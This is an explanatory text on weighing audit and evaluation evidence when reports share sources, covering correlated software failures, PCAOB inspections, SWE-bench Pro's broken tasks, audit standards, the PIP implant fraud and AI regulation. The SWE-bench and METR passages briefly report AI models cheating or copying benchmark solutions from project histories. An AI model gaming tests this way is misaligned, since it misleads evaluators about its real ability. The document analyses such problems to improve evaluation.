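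In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more.

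Six of the programs never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Versions from different universities also failed together. One version from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. By chance they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

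Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees.

One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, developed this idea mathematically. Suppose 90% of faults are easy to find and each auditor misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each auditor misses 80%. Each auditor then misses 9.8% of faults overall. Two auditors would both miss the same 6.4% of faults, almost all of them hard ones, even if neither influences the other. If their misses were independent across all faults, that figure would be about 1%.

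Knight and Leveson offered this as one hypothesis among several. Another was that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, leaving the common ones behind. They also cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program and might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing their work.

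Difficulty seems to explain less about the language-model judges. Kohli found that how much people disagreed on each question accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on MNLI. But questions that are hard for models may be easy for people, and human disagreement would not reveal those.

It is also hard to prove that two evaluators are independent when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must be extremely reliable. A reader usually has to judge independence from how the evaluators did their work.

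### Signs of a shared source

Reports can share much more than logs. The following are the main things to look for.

| What the reports share | Mistake that can reach all of them | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Logs or transcripts | Missing or altered entries | Data section, especially words such as "provided by the developer" |
| Benchmark | Wrong answer key, or questions the model saw in training | Benchmark name and version, number of questions, random seed |
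| Model used as judge | A bias towards some models' answers | Scoring section and appendices with prompts |
| Method | A scoring rule that overlooks the same failures | Methods section and the protocol it cites |
| Funder | Pressure towards the same conclusion | Funding and conflict-of-interest statements |
| Each other's drafts | An error that one author copies from another | Acknowledgements, citations and publication dates |

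A shared judge can be a problem even if the reports test different systems. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare pairs of answers, and found that all four favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes. Two evaluators who use the same judge may therefore both rate a system highly because the judge favours its style.

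The shared source can also be in a benchmark's answer key. Kohli chose not to use a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, because its creators had taken some of the correct answers from a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. Judges from those model families would have been graded partly against answers from their own family. Kohli explains this in the limitations section.

It is harder to detect that one auditor relied on another's draft. If there is a 50% chance that the second auditor in the worked chain copied the first one's verdict, the ratio for two favourable reports falls from 2.88 to 2.45. An acknowledgement of the other auditor's comments is a good reason to ask who reached a conclusion first, though it doesn't prove copying.

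The most reliable method is to trace each important figure back through the citations to someone who observed the system. If two figures trace back to the same test, they count as one observation, however many documents cite it. Matching sample sizes, dates and model versions suggest a common source, as does an unusual error that appears in both reports. It is safest to follow Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule that "unknown is not independent" when a report does not disclose its source.

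### One test run behind three documents

Regulators sometimes summarise what AI models can do in a single sentence. In a joint statement in May 2026, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote that the cyber capabilities of current frontier models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve". Someone who has read similar claims elsewhere needs to know whether this statement draws on separate tests from those behind the other claims.

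A developer claims that its new model cannot break into a company network without human help. It runs the model once on 50 simulated networks and reports in its system card that the model broke into none of them. An external evaluator then publishes a report that also gives a result of 0 out of 50. A regulator later writes that "the developer and an independent evaluator" both found the model unable to break into networks.

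The reader checks the method sections. The developer and the evaluator both describe 50 networks, the same version of the model and a run on 14 February. The evaluator explains that it rescored transcripts the developer had supplied. The regulator cites only these two documents.

```
model --> test run --> system card ----------> regulator's summary
             |                                        ^
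             +-------> external evaluation -----------+
```

Suppose 90% of models without this ability complete such a run with no break-ins, and 30% of models with the ability also do so, perhaps because the time limit is too short. The developer reports "no break-ins" for 98% of runs that had none, but also for 25% of runs that had some, because it explains away doubtful cases. The evaluator reports "no break-ins" for 98% of runs that had none and 5% of runs that had some. The regulator issues its summary if and only if both documents are favourable.

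| What the reader has read | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| The system card | 1.93 | 66% |
| The system card and the evaluation | 2.92 | 74% |
| All three documents | 2.92 | 74% |
| Only the regulator's summary | 2.92 | 74% |

The evaluation removes most of the doubt about the developer's scoring, but rescoring the transcripts cannot show what the model would have done with more time. The regulator's summary adds nothing for someone who has read the other two documents, because once their contents are known, what the summary says does not depend on whether the claim is true. A reader who treated all three as independent would multiply the likelihood ratios 1.93, 2.70 (the evaluation's own) and 2.92, and would be 94% confident instead of 74%.

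If the evaluator had built its own simulated networks and run the model on them, with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, the system card and the evaluation would have had a joint ratio of 5.2, and the reader could have been 84% confident.

### When agreement and disagreement are informative

Separate data can make a second report far more valuable. In the worked chain, two favourable reports would have the full ratio of 4.61 if each auditor had used separately collected logs with unrelated errors, which is more than any number of auditors could achieve with one set of logs. The collection methods should also differ, since two sets of logs from the same faulty software may both miss the same breach.

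A regulator who wants a second opinion may therefore do better with an auditor who works differently from the first than with the next most accurate one. Li and colleagues found something similar with panels of five or seven judges. They started with the most accurate judges and replaced one or two with models that ranked 15th or lower out of 32. This made the panels' errors 25% to 56% more diverse, by the study's measure of effective size, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

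The meaning of a disagreement between auditors also depends on whether they share a source. If two auditors read the same logs and only one reports favourably, the system cannot be the reason they differ. One of them has misread the logs, or they have applied different standards. Suppose each auditor misreads 10% of logs, whether or not the logs are clean. A split verdict is then equally likely for clean and unclean logs, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence about the system.

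The auditors in the worked chain are less even-handed. They pass 20% of logs that show a breach but fail only 5% of clean ones, so when they disagree, the unfavourable report is more likely to be correct. A split verdict from them has a ratio of 0.42, which lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 30%. But someone can check the logs to find out which auditor was right. Once the reader knows whether the logs are clean, neither verdict matters for judging the system, though the mistake is a reason to be wary of other reports by the auditor who made it.

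METR's lowest and highest time-horizon estimates for Sol differ only in how cheating was scored. If one evaluator had published the lowest and another the highest, more runs would not have settled their disagreement.

If two auditors with separate data disagree, both may be right. One might test a chatbot on the developer's website and find no leaks, while the other tests it in the phone app and finds several. Averaging their verdicts would hide their most useful finding, that the leaks are in the app.

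## What a defective, withdrawn or missing report shows about the system

A reader may learn that an auditor did careless work or withdrew a report, or that an expected report never came out. Such news is sometimes a good reason to become suspicious of the system, but often it only returns the reader to what they believed before the audit, and sometimes it should change nothing.

### Losing support and gaining counter-evidence

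In the earlier example, an auditor seems to pass 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a favourable report raises the probability of safety from 50% to 82%. If the reader then discovers that this auditor passes every system, the report's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 50%. The reader has no more reason to think the system unsafe than before the audit, even though a drop of 32 percentage points feels like evidence against it.

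Discovering that the auditor passes everything counts against the system only if developers of unsafe systems are more likely to hire such an auditor than developers of safe ones. Suppose 40% of developers with unsafe systems do so, and 20% of developers with safe systems. The likelihood ratio of safe to unsafe is then 0.5, which lowers the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 33%.

Other evidence can limit or prevent the loss of support when a report is discredited. Someone who also has a favourable report from a second auditor, with separate tests and the same pass rates, can still rely on that report. In the worked chain, someone who has found the developer's logs clean loses nothing when the auditor's report on them turns out to be worthless.

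| What the reader has | Before the discovery | Auditor passes everything | Unsafe developers are also twice as likely to hire such an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourable report | 82% | 50% | 33% |
| That report and a second one from separate tests | 95% | 82% | 69% |
| The report and the clean logs behind it | 76% | 76% | 61% |

The last column assumes that the second report, or the clean logs, would be equally common whichever auditor the developer had hired.

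The reader can tell a loss of support from counter-evidence by comparing the new probability with the one they would have had if nobody had audited the system. In the top row that baseline is 50%, so only the fall from 50% to 33% reflects evidence against the system.

Many defects weaken a report without making it worthless. If the auditor skipped half of the planned tests, and this raised the share of unsafe systems that pass from 20% to 45%, a favourable report would still have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability that the system is safe would be 67%. Discrediting an unfavourable report raises that probability. An unfavourable report from the original auditor lowers it to 11%, but if the auditor turns out to fail every system, it returns to 50%.

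### What a deficient audit implies about a company's accounts

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, publishes criticism of audits every year. Its inspectors select some of a firm's completed audits, read the work papers for the areas they consider most important or risky, and interview the audit team. If they believe they have found a fault, they send the firm a written comment and consider its reply. Part I.A of a public inspection report covers the most serious faults, where the board believes the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it issued the audit report.

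According to PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, such a deficiency "does not necessarily mean that the issuer's financial statements are materially misstated". (The issuer is the company whose accounts the firm audited.) It also doesn't necessarily mean that the company has undisclosed material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting. The only exceptions are audits whose opinion proved incorrect. The board often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, because its inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

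The board also gives no assurance that audits or accounts are free of faults that an inspection report doesn't mention.

The board published its latest reports on the six largest firms in August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the shares of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
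|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These rates do not describe all of a firm's audits. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. The board also warns that results may not be comparable from year to year, because inspectors look at different audits and areas.

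The combined rate for the four biggest firms fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members, and the board took up to nine weeks longer to approve some of the four reports than others. The author suspects that firms persuaded the board or the Commission to remove findings, but admits this is speculation about a confidential process. The rates alone cannot show whether audits improved or inspections weakened, because the same fall would have occurred if audits had stayed the same and inspectors had reported only two in five of the faults they used to report.

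### How often deficient audits precede restatements

A company that discovers a serious error in its published accounts has to correct, or restate, them. In his working paper *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, the economist Daniel Aobdia used confidential PCAOB data to identify 3,997 inspected audits for the fiscal years 2003 to 2012. Companies eventually restated the accounts covered by 15% of the 1,074 deficient audits and 10% of the 2,923 others.

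A deficiency therefore raised the probability of a restatement from 11%, the average for all the inspected audits, to 15%. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.4, so it was weak evidence against the accounts. The inspections themselves may also have caused part of the difference, since a fault found by an inspector can lead a company to correct its accounts. Aobdia's published study *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* again found that restatements were associated with deficiencies, whether PCAOB inspectors or the audit firms' own internal reviewers had identified them.

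The kind of deficiency matters too. Wang found in *PCAOB inspection of audit firms and client financial statement restatements* that deficiencies in auditing goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another business) were more likely to accompany goodwill restatements if they involved a departure from accounting rules. Wang found no such difference for revenue.

The audit industry cites much lower figures. Teitelbaum's *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm's Audit Quality?* (2024), written for the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, reports that inspectors found 1,451 of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022. Only 37 of the inspections led to a "Big R" restatement, in which a company announces that investors can no longer rely on its earlier accounts. Even if all 37 involved deficient audits, they would make up only 2.5% of the deficient audits.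 For the 2025 inspections, the Center's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) counts one restatement among 312 audits.

These figures leave out errors found in other ways, whereas Aobdia counted every restatement for accounting reasons or fraud, whoever found the error. Teitelbaum's further claim that inspections confirm the auditors' opinions 99% of the time goes too far, because inspectors who cannot examine a company's books cannot confirm that its accounts are right.

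Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, made a related objection in a speech covered by Ho's *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality* (2024): "If errors are not uncovered, there is no restatement." She thought some errors might never come to light unless the company changed its auditor. PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that from 2005 to 2024, 29% of companies with a Big R restatement had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. This gives her view some support, since new auditors may find what their predecessors missed, but troubled companies may also change auditors more often.

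Williams agreed that a careless audit does not always mean the accounts are wrong, because the company's own managers and controls may have got them right. A reader who learns that an audit was deficient should therefore stop relying on the auditor's opinion, but should lower their confidence in the accounts to only slightly below what it would have been without an audit. How much their confidence should fall depends on how much they had relied on the audit.

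### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

A defective test of an AI model raises the same problem, but the error can go in either direction. The benchmark SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can add features to real software projects. A model passes a task if its code passes hidden tests and doesn't break anything that worked before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark. In July, OpenAI retracted the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

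OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the benchmark may contain further faults.

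OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

| Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| The hidden tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, such as one particular way of writing the code | Too low |
| The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce | Too low |
| The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Too low |
| The tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | Too high |

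The engineers chose the last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. In both reviews, about a quarter of all tasks had a main fault that makes correct work fail. Most of the known faults make models look worse than they are.

But some scores were also too high because models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for this reason. If a quarter of the tasks had been impossible to pass without cheating, a model that didn't cheat could not have scored much above 75%. The best score was 80.3%, so either many of the broken tasks were still passable or some models had found the answers elsewhere.

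Earlier scores still have some value, even if 219 of the 731 public tasks are broken and only 512 are sound. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 23.3% passed 170 tasks, so it passed at most 33% of the sound ones. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so it passed at least 368 of the sound ones, or 72%, even if it passed every broken task. The broken tasks therefore cannot account for the whole rise, although copying might account for some of it. A difference of two percentage points between models is only about 15 tasks and could come entirely from broken ones.

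A model's failure on a broken task is not evidence that the model is weak. Suppose a strong model solves 90% of sound tasks and a weak one solves 40%. Failure on a sound task is then six times as likely for the weak model. But if the hidden tests require a function name that the instructions don't give, both models will nearly always fail, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Anyone who lowered their opinion of the model because of that failure should raise it again.

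The discovery that correct work was marked as failing affects different claims about the system differently. It removes some evidence against the claim that the model can write reliable software, but also some support for the claim that the model is too weak at programming to do serious harm. OpenAI uses coding results both to measure progress and to make decisions about safety, so it has reason to worry about scores that are too low as well as too high.

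### When no report appears

The absence of a favourable report counts against the system claim only if the reader had some chance of seeing such a report. The philosopher Sober, whose examples of absent evidence include missing fossils, measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio. Fossils form so rarely that failing to find one is only weak evidence that a species never existed. A reader can assess a missing audit report the same way, by comparing the probability of having no report if the system is safe with the probability if it is unsafe.

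Suppose everybody knows that an audit took place, and the developer publishes favourable reports and suppresses all others. With the usual pass rates, a safe system leads to silence 10% of the time and an unsafe one 80% of the time. The ratio is 1 to 8, so silence lowers the probability of safety from 50% to 11%. Reading the unfavourable report would lower it by the same amount, because under these assumptions the developer is silent only when the report is unfavourable.

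If there was only an even chance that the developer commissioned an audit, there is a more innocent explanation:

```
Pr(silence | safe)   = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55
Pr(silence | unsafe) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90
```

The ratio is 0.61, and the probability falls only to 38%.

| What the reader knows | Silence if safe | Silence if unsafe | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| An audit took place, and the developer publishes every favourable report | 10% | 80% | 11% |
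| An audit took place, but the developer keeps a quarter of favourable reports confidential | 32.5% | 85% | 28% |
| There was an even chance of an audit | 55% | 90% | 38% |
| There was a 1 in 10 chance of an audit | 91% | 98% | 48% |
| The developer never publishes audit reports | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that developers of safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to commission an audit. If developers who expect to fail avoid audits, a missing report is stronger evidence that the system is unsafe than the lower rows suggest. A report may also be missing because the audit is still in progress, so a reader has to allow enough time for it to finish before treating the absence as evidence.

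Asking the developer whether an audit took place can be very informative. In the third row, the reader should think there is a 31% chance that an audit took place and went badly. If the developer credibly says there was no audit, the probability of safety returns to 50%. If the developer admits there was one but won't share the result, the probability of safety falls to 11%, unless there is good reason to think a favourable report would have stayed secret too.

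The absence of a report can also be a good sign if only bad results are published. American law requires the PCAOB to keep its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within that time. In the first year, the absence of published criticism therefore shows nothing about the firm. Later, it suggests that the board either had no criticisms or was satisfied with the firm's response. If the firm does not fix the problems in time, the board publishes its criticisms, and a notice from PCAOB (2026) lists an expanded report on one such firm. The same notice announces an update to another inspection report after a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, so criticism of an audit may itself need correcting.

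### Questions to ask when an auditor withdraws a report

An unexplained withdrawal is hard to interpret, but a reader can still estimate its effect. Suppose auditors later withdraw 2% of their favourable reports on safe systems and 10% of those on unsafe ones. The withdrawal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which reduces the report's ratio of 4.5 to a combined 0.9. This leaves the probability of safety at 47%, so the withdrawal slightly more than cancels the report's support.

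Once the reader knows the reason, it replaces this estimate. Answering the following questions in order then helps to avoid counting the same bad news twice.

1. **What did the report conclude, and about which system?** If the report was unfavourable, its withdrawal may be good news for the system. If it concerned a version that nobody uses any more, the withdrawal may not matter.
2. **Why did the auditor withdraw it?** A missing signature tells the reader almost nothing about the system. A mistake in the auditor's method removes support. A newly discovered fault in the system counts directly against the claim, and may settle the matter.
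3. **What would I believe if this report had never existed?** If the only problem is the auditor's work, the reader should go back to that probability and no lower. If part of the work was sound, the report may still provide some support.
4. **What else relied on the report?** A certificate that a certification body issued only because of the report loses its support too, even if the body has not withdrawn it.
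5. **What evidence did not rely on it?** Separate tests, records of actual use and the reader's own checks keep their full value, unless they have the same defect.
6. **Does the reason reveal anything about the developer?** If the auditor withdrew because the developer had altered the logs, the reader has to ask how much more often developers do this when their systems are unsafe. If the answer is four times as often, a reader who had returned to 50% should go down to 20%.
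7. **Is anyone repeating the audit, and when should the result appear?** If the developer has promised to publish a new report by a certain date and none appears, the reader should treat that silence as further evidence.

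## How audit standards and AI law let one party rely on another's work

Financial auditors rely on other people's work in almost every large audit. They use figures from the client's computers, audits of foreign subsidiaries by other firms, and assurances from outside companies that run the client's payroll or data centre. The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries use, set out how much of this work an auditor may accept and who is responsible for any errors in it.

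### Records that the audited company produced

ISA 500, *Audit Evidence*, requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose. Where necessary, the auditor must get evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and judge whether it is precise and detailed enough. For example, an auditor who checks revenue by multiplying prices by quantities sold needs correct prices and a full record of sales. An auditor who checks whether managers authorised every payment will learn little from a sample of a list that omits some payments.

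An auditor has to test the accuracy and completeness of a chatbot's log in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor can pick entries from the log and compare them with an independent record of the same conversations. But the auditor could check 10,000 entries this way without discovering that the phone app keeps no log at all. To test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the log, for instance by holding 60 conversations through ordinary customer accounts and then looking for them in the log. If all 60 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log omits fewer than 5% of such conversations, provided the developer could not recognise the accounts.

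ISA 200, on the auditor's overall objectives, lets auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. If they do have doubts, or if two sources conflict, ISA 500 requires them to work out what further checks they need. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from independent outsiders rather than the company, and when auditors obtain it directly rather than second-hand.

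A separate rule covers experts the company hired, such as a valuer of its property. Depending on how much the expert's work matters, the auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the work, and judge whether it is suitable evidence. An AI auditor who finds a consultant's safety evaluation in the developer's files is in the same position, and can't rely on the evaluation just because it exists or because of the consultant's name.

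A company's managers are responsible for its accounts, and the auditor is responsible for the opinion on them, even when that opinion depends on a spreadsheet the company supplied.

The current ISA 500 has applied, with later amendments, since December 2009. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed a revision on 5 August 2026 and invited comments until 15 December. The proposal would strengthen the requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable, and update the definition of audit evidence for digital records. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text, so auditors will use the existing version for at least another year.

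### Work by other auditors

A large company may have subsidiaries in 30 countries, each with a local auditor. The group auditor gives an opinion on the combined accounts under ISA 600, which the IAASB revised for accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2023.

Before using a local auditor's work, the group auditor must ask the local auditor to confirm that they will follow the relevant ethical rules, including those on independence. The group auditor must also determine whether the local auditor has the competence and time for the job. If the local auditor is not independent, the group auditor must get the evidence some other way, because extra checking can't make up for a lack of independence.

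The group auditor then directs and supervises the local auditor, reviews the work, and decides whether it is adequate. The group auditor does not have to repeat the local tests, and judges how much of the local auditor's file to read based on the risks and on its own involvement during the audit.

The group auditor takes full responsibility for the result. The audit report must not mention the local auditor unless the law requires it. If it does, the report must explain that the mention does not reduce the group auditor's responsibility. In the United States, PCAOB standards also allow a lead auditor to divide responsibility with another firm, if the report discloses which part of the accounts the other firm audited. A reader of such a report has two auditors to assess.

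The certification body in the chatbot example did much less than a group auditor. It only read the auditor's report. It did not choose the auditor, plan the work or look at the files, and it was not responsible for the auditor's mistakes.

### Work at outside providers

ISA 402 covers companies that outsource part of their work. Suppose a payroll provider has 500 clients. Inspections by every client's auditor would take up most of its time, so it can instead hire one auditor to examine its controls, then give all 500 clients the report.

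A Type 1 report covers how the provider described and designed its controls as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. In the United States, these are called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports.

| Report | Subject | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that affect clients' financial reporting | The controls and, in a Type 2 report, the tests and results |
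| SOC 2 | Controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | The same |
| SOC 3 | The same subjects as SOC 2 | A short report for the public, without the detailed tests |

Before relying on a report of this kind, the client's auditor must be satisfied that the provider's auditor is competent and independent of the provider, and that the standards behind the report are adequate. The client's auditor may then accept the results without repeating the tests, but has to check whether the report fits the client:

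- **The period.** If the report covers January to September and the client's year ends in December, nobody has tested the last three months.
- **The client's own controls.** The provider may assume that clients promptly remove former employees from the payroll. If this client doesn't, the provider's excellent controls will pay people who have left.
- **Excluded companies.** The report may leave out a subcontractor, such as the cloud company that stores the payroll data.
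- **Failed tests.** A report can have a favourable overall opinion and still list faults in the one control that matters to this client.

The client's auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the client's accounts and must not mention the provider's auditor in a clean opinion unless the law requires it.

The ISA 402 arrangement would suit a company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model. The company's auditor usually can't direct the audit of the underlying model, as ISA 600 would require, but could use a report on it. Checking the company's own controls would be particularly useful. For example, the model developer's report might be based on the assumption that customers leave a content filter on, and the auditor could find out whether the company did.

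### Accreditation and certificates for AI management systems

Certification uses a different arrangement, in which a certification body audits a firm against a standard and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial, partly by watching some of its audits. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another through international associations.

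The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under those general rules, a certification body may not sell consultancy on management systems, and the people who did an audit can't decide on the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

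ISO/IEC 42006 therefore gives a reader some reason to trust the certification body. Ghanem and Al-Bander class it with the professional codes that regulate who controls an auditor. However, it can't extend what the certificate shows about a particular model beyond what ISO/IEC 42001 requires the auditors to examine. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and act on the results, but it sets no maximum rate of data leaks or wrong answers.

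Suppose a certified firm has 20 models, and the auditors examine the files for three of them. If the firm skipped its required safety tests for one model, the chance that the auditors picked that model is 15%. Even if they examined the files for all 20 and found that the firm had followed every procedure, one model could still leak customers' data because the firm's tests were too easy. All 20 models come from the same certified firm, so the certificate can't help a buyer tell the leaking model from the others.

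The certificate may still be slight evidence about any one of the firm's models, because firms with orderly procedures probably make better models. If 60% of good models and 50% of bad ones came from certified firms, the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, which would raise the probability that a model is good from 50% to about 55%. The certificate would be much stronger evidence for a claim about the firm, such as that someone there is responsible for handling incidents.

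Davis and colleagues describe a principle from aerospace audits that explains the difference. Under it, auditors must test at the level of the requirement, so finding a fault in a whole system requires a test of the whole system. Similarly, a claim about a model needs evidence from that model. To guard against the confusion, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids firms to put a management-system certification mark on a product, or to use the mark in any way that suggests the product is certified.

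It also makes the certified firm responsible for meeting the standard, and the certification body responsible only for having enough evidence for its decision. No party above the firm in this chain is responsible for the model, whereas a group auditor is responsible for every subsidiary.

Brundage and colleagues would give more power to the bodies that oversee auditors. Their "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

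### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a government. In 1997 PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and design documents, and PIP could then put the CE mark on its implants.

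The documents described an approved medical gel, but in 2010 the French medical regulator found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet required quality standards. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of aggravated fraud in 2013.

According to *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and in those years it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Mas told French police that staff hid the evidence before the visits.

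TÜV's certificate accurately reflected what PIP had shown it, and surgeons and patients relied on the certificate. But none of them had opened an implant to check that its contents matched the documents.

A check for accuracy and completeness like the one in ISA 500 would probably have exposed the fraud. To use invented figures, 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel each need 30 tonnes of gel. If the invoices show that the company bought only 10 tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else. The auditor could also have asked the gel's supplier how much the company bought, without relying on the company's invoices.

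The EU directive in force at the time allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test products, but the Court of Justice held that TÜV had no general duty to do either, or to examine business records. TÜV did have to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that an implant might not meet the requirements. This resembles the rule that auditors may treat records as genuine until they have reason to doubt them, and it has the same weakness, because a certifier who checks only the documents is unlikely to find a reason for doubt.

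National courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. In 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the patient's claim in the *Schmitt* case. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other patients.

The EU has since closed the gap for medical devices. Under its 2017 regulation, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the products.

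### What AI laws and pledges require

The next table shows how four arrangements for AI, as they stood in early October 2026, deal with the problems that arose at PIP.

| Arrangement | What the outside assessor sees | Who appoints and pays | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, where a notified body takes part | Documents and data, and the model as a last resort | The provider | News of certificates granted, refused or withdrawn, and documents on request |
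| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The model and what the developer supplies | The developer | The developer's report, with the evaluators' reports where available |
| Illinois act | Company documents without redactions | The developer | A redacted audit report |
| White House accord | Not specified | The company | No report required |

In all four, the company chooses the assessor. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale has four grades for who controls the auditor. Self-review gets the lowest grade, and a second team in the same reporting line gets the second-lowest. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets the second-highest. The highest goes to an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone else and has enforceable rights of access.

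**EU AI Act.** Providers of many high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, will assess their own conformity with the Act, without an outside assessor. A biometric system needs assessment by a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant European standards, and AI built into a regulated product follows the procedure for that product. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

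A notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical documentation and can access training and test data. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run suitable tests itself. It can access the trained model only after exhausting all other reasonable means. After issuing a certificate, it must carry out periodic audits, during which it can run further tests but doesn't have to. The old medical-device rules also left such tests to the notified body's discretion, and TÜV didn't order any.

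Davis and colleagues criticise the Act for giving little guidance on where in a system an audit should take place, who should be involved and what they should evaluate. They also note that it is still unclear how much a company must modify another developer's model before it takes on legal duties of its own. Until that is settled, the two companies could each believe the other is responsible for the assessment.

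Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise that qualified independent outsiders, as well as their own staff, will evaluate models that pose systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

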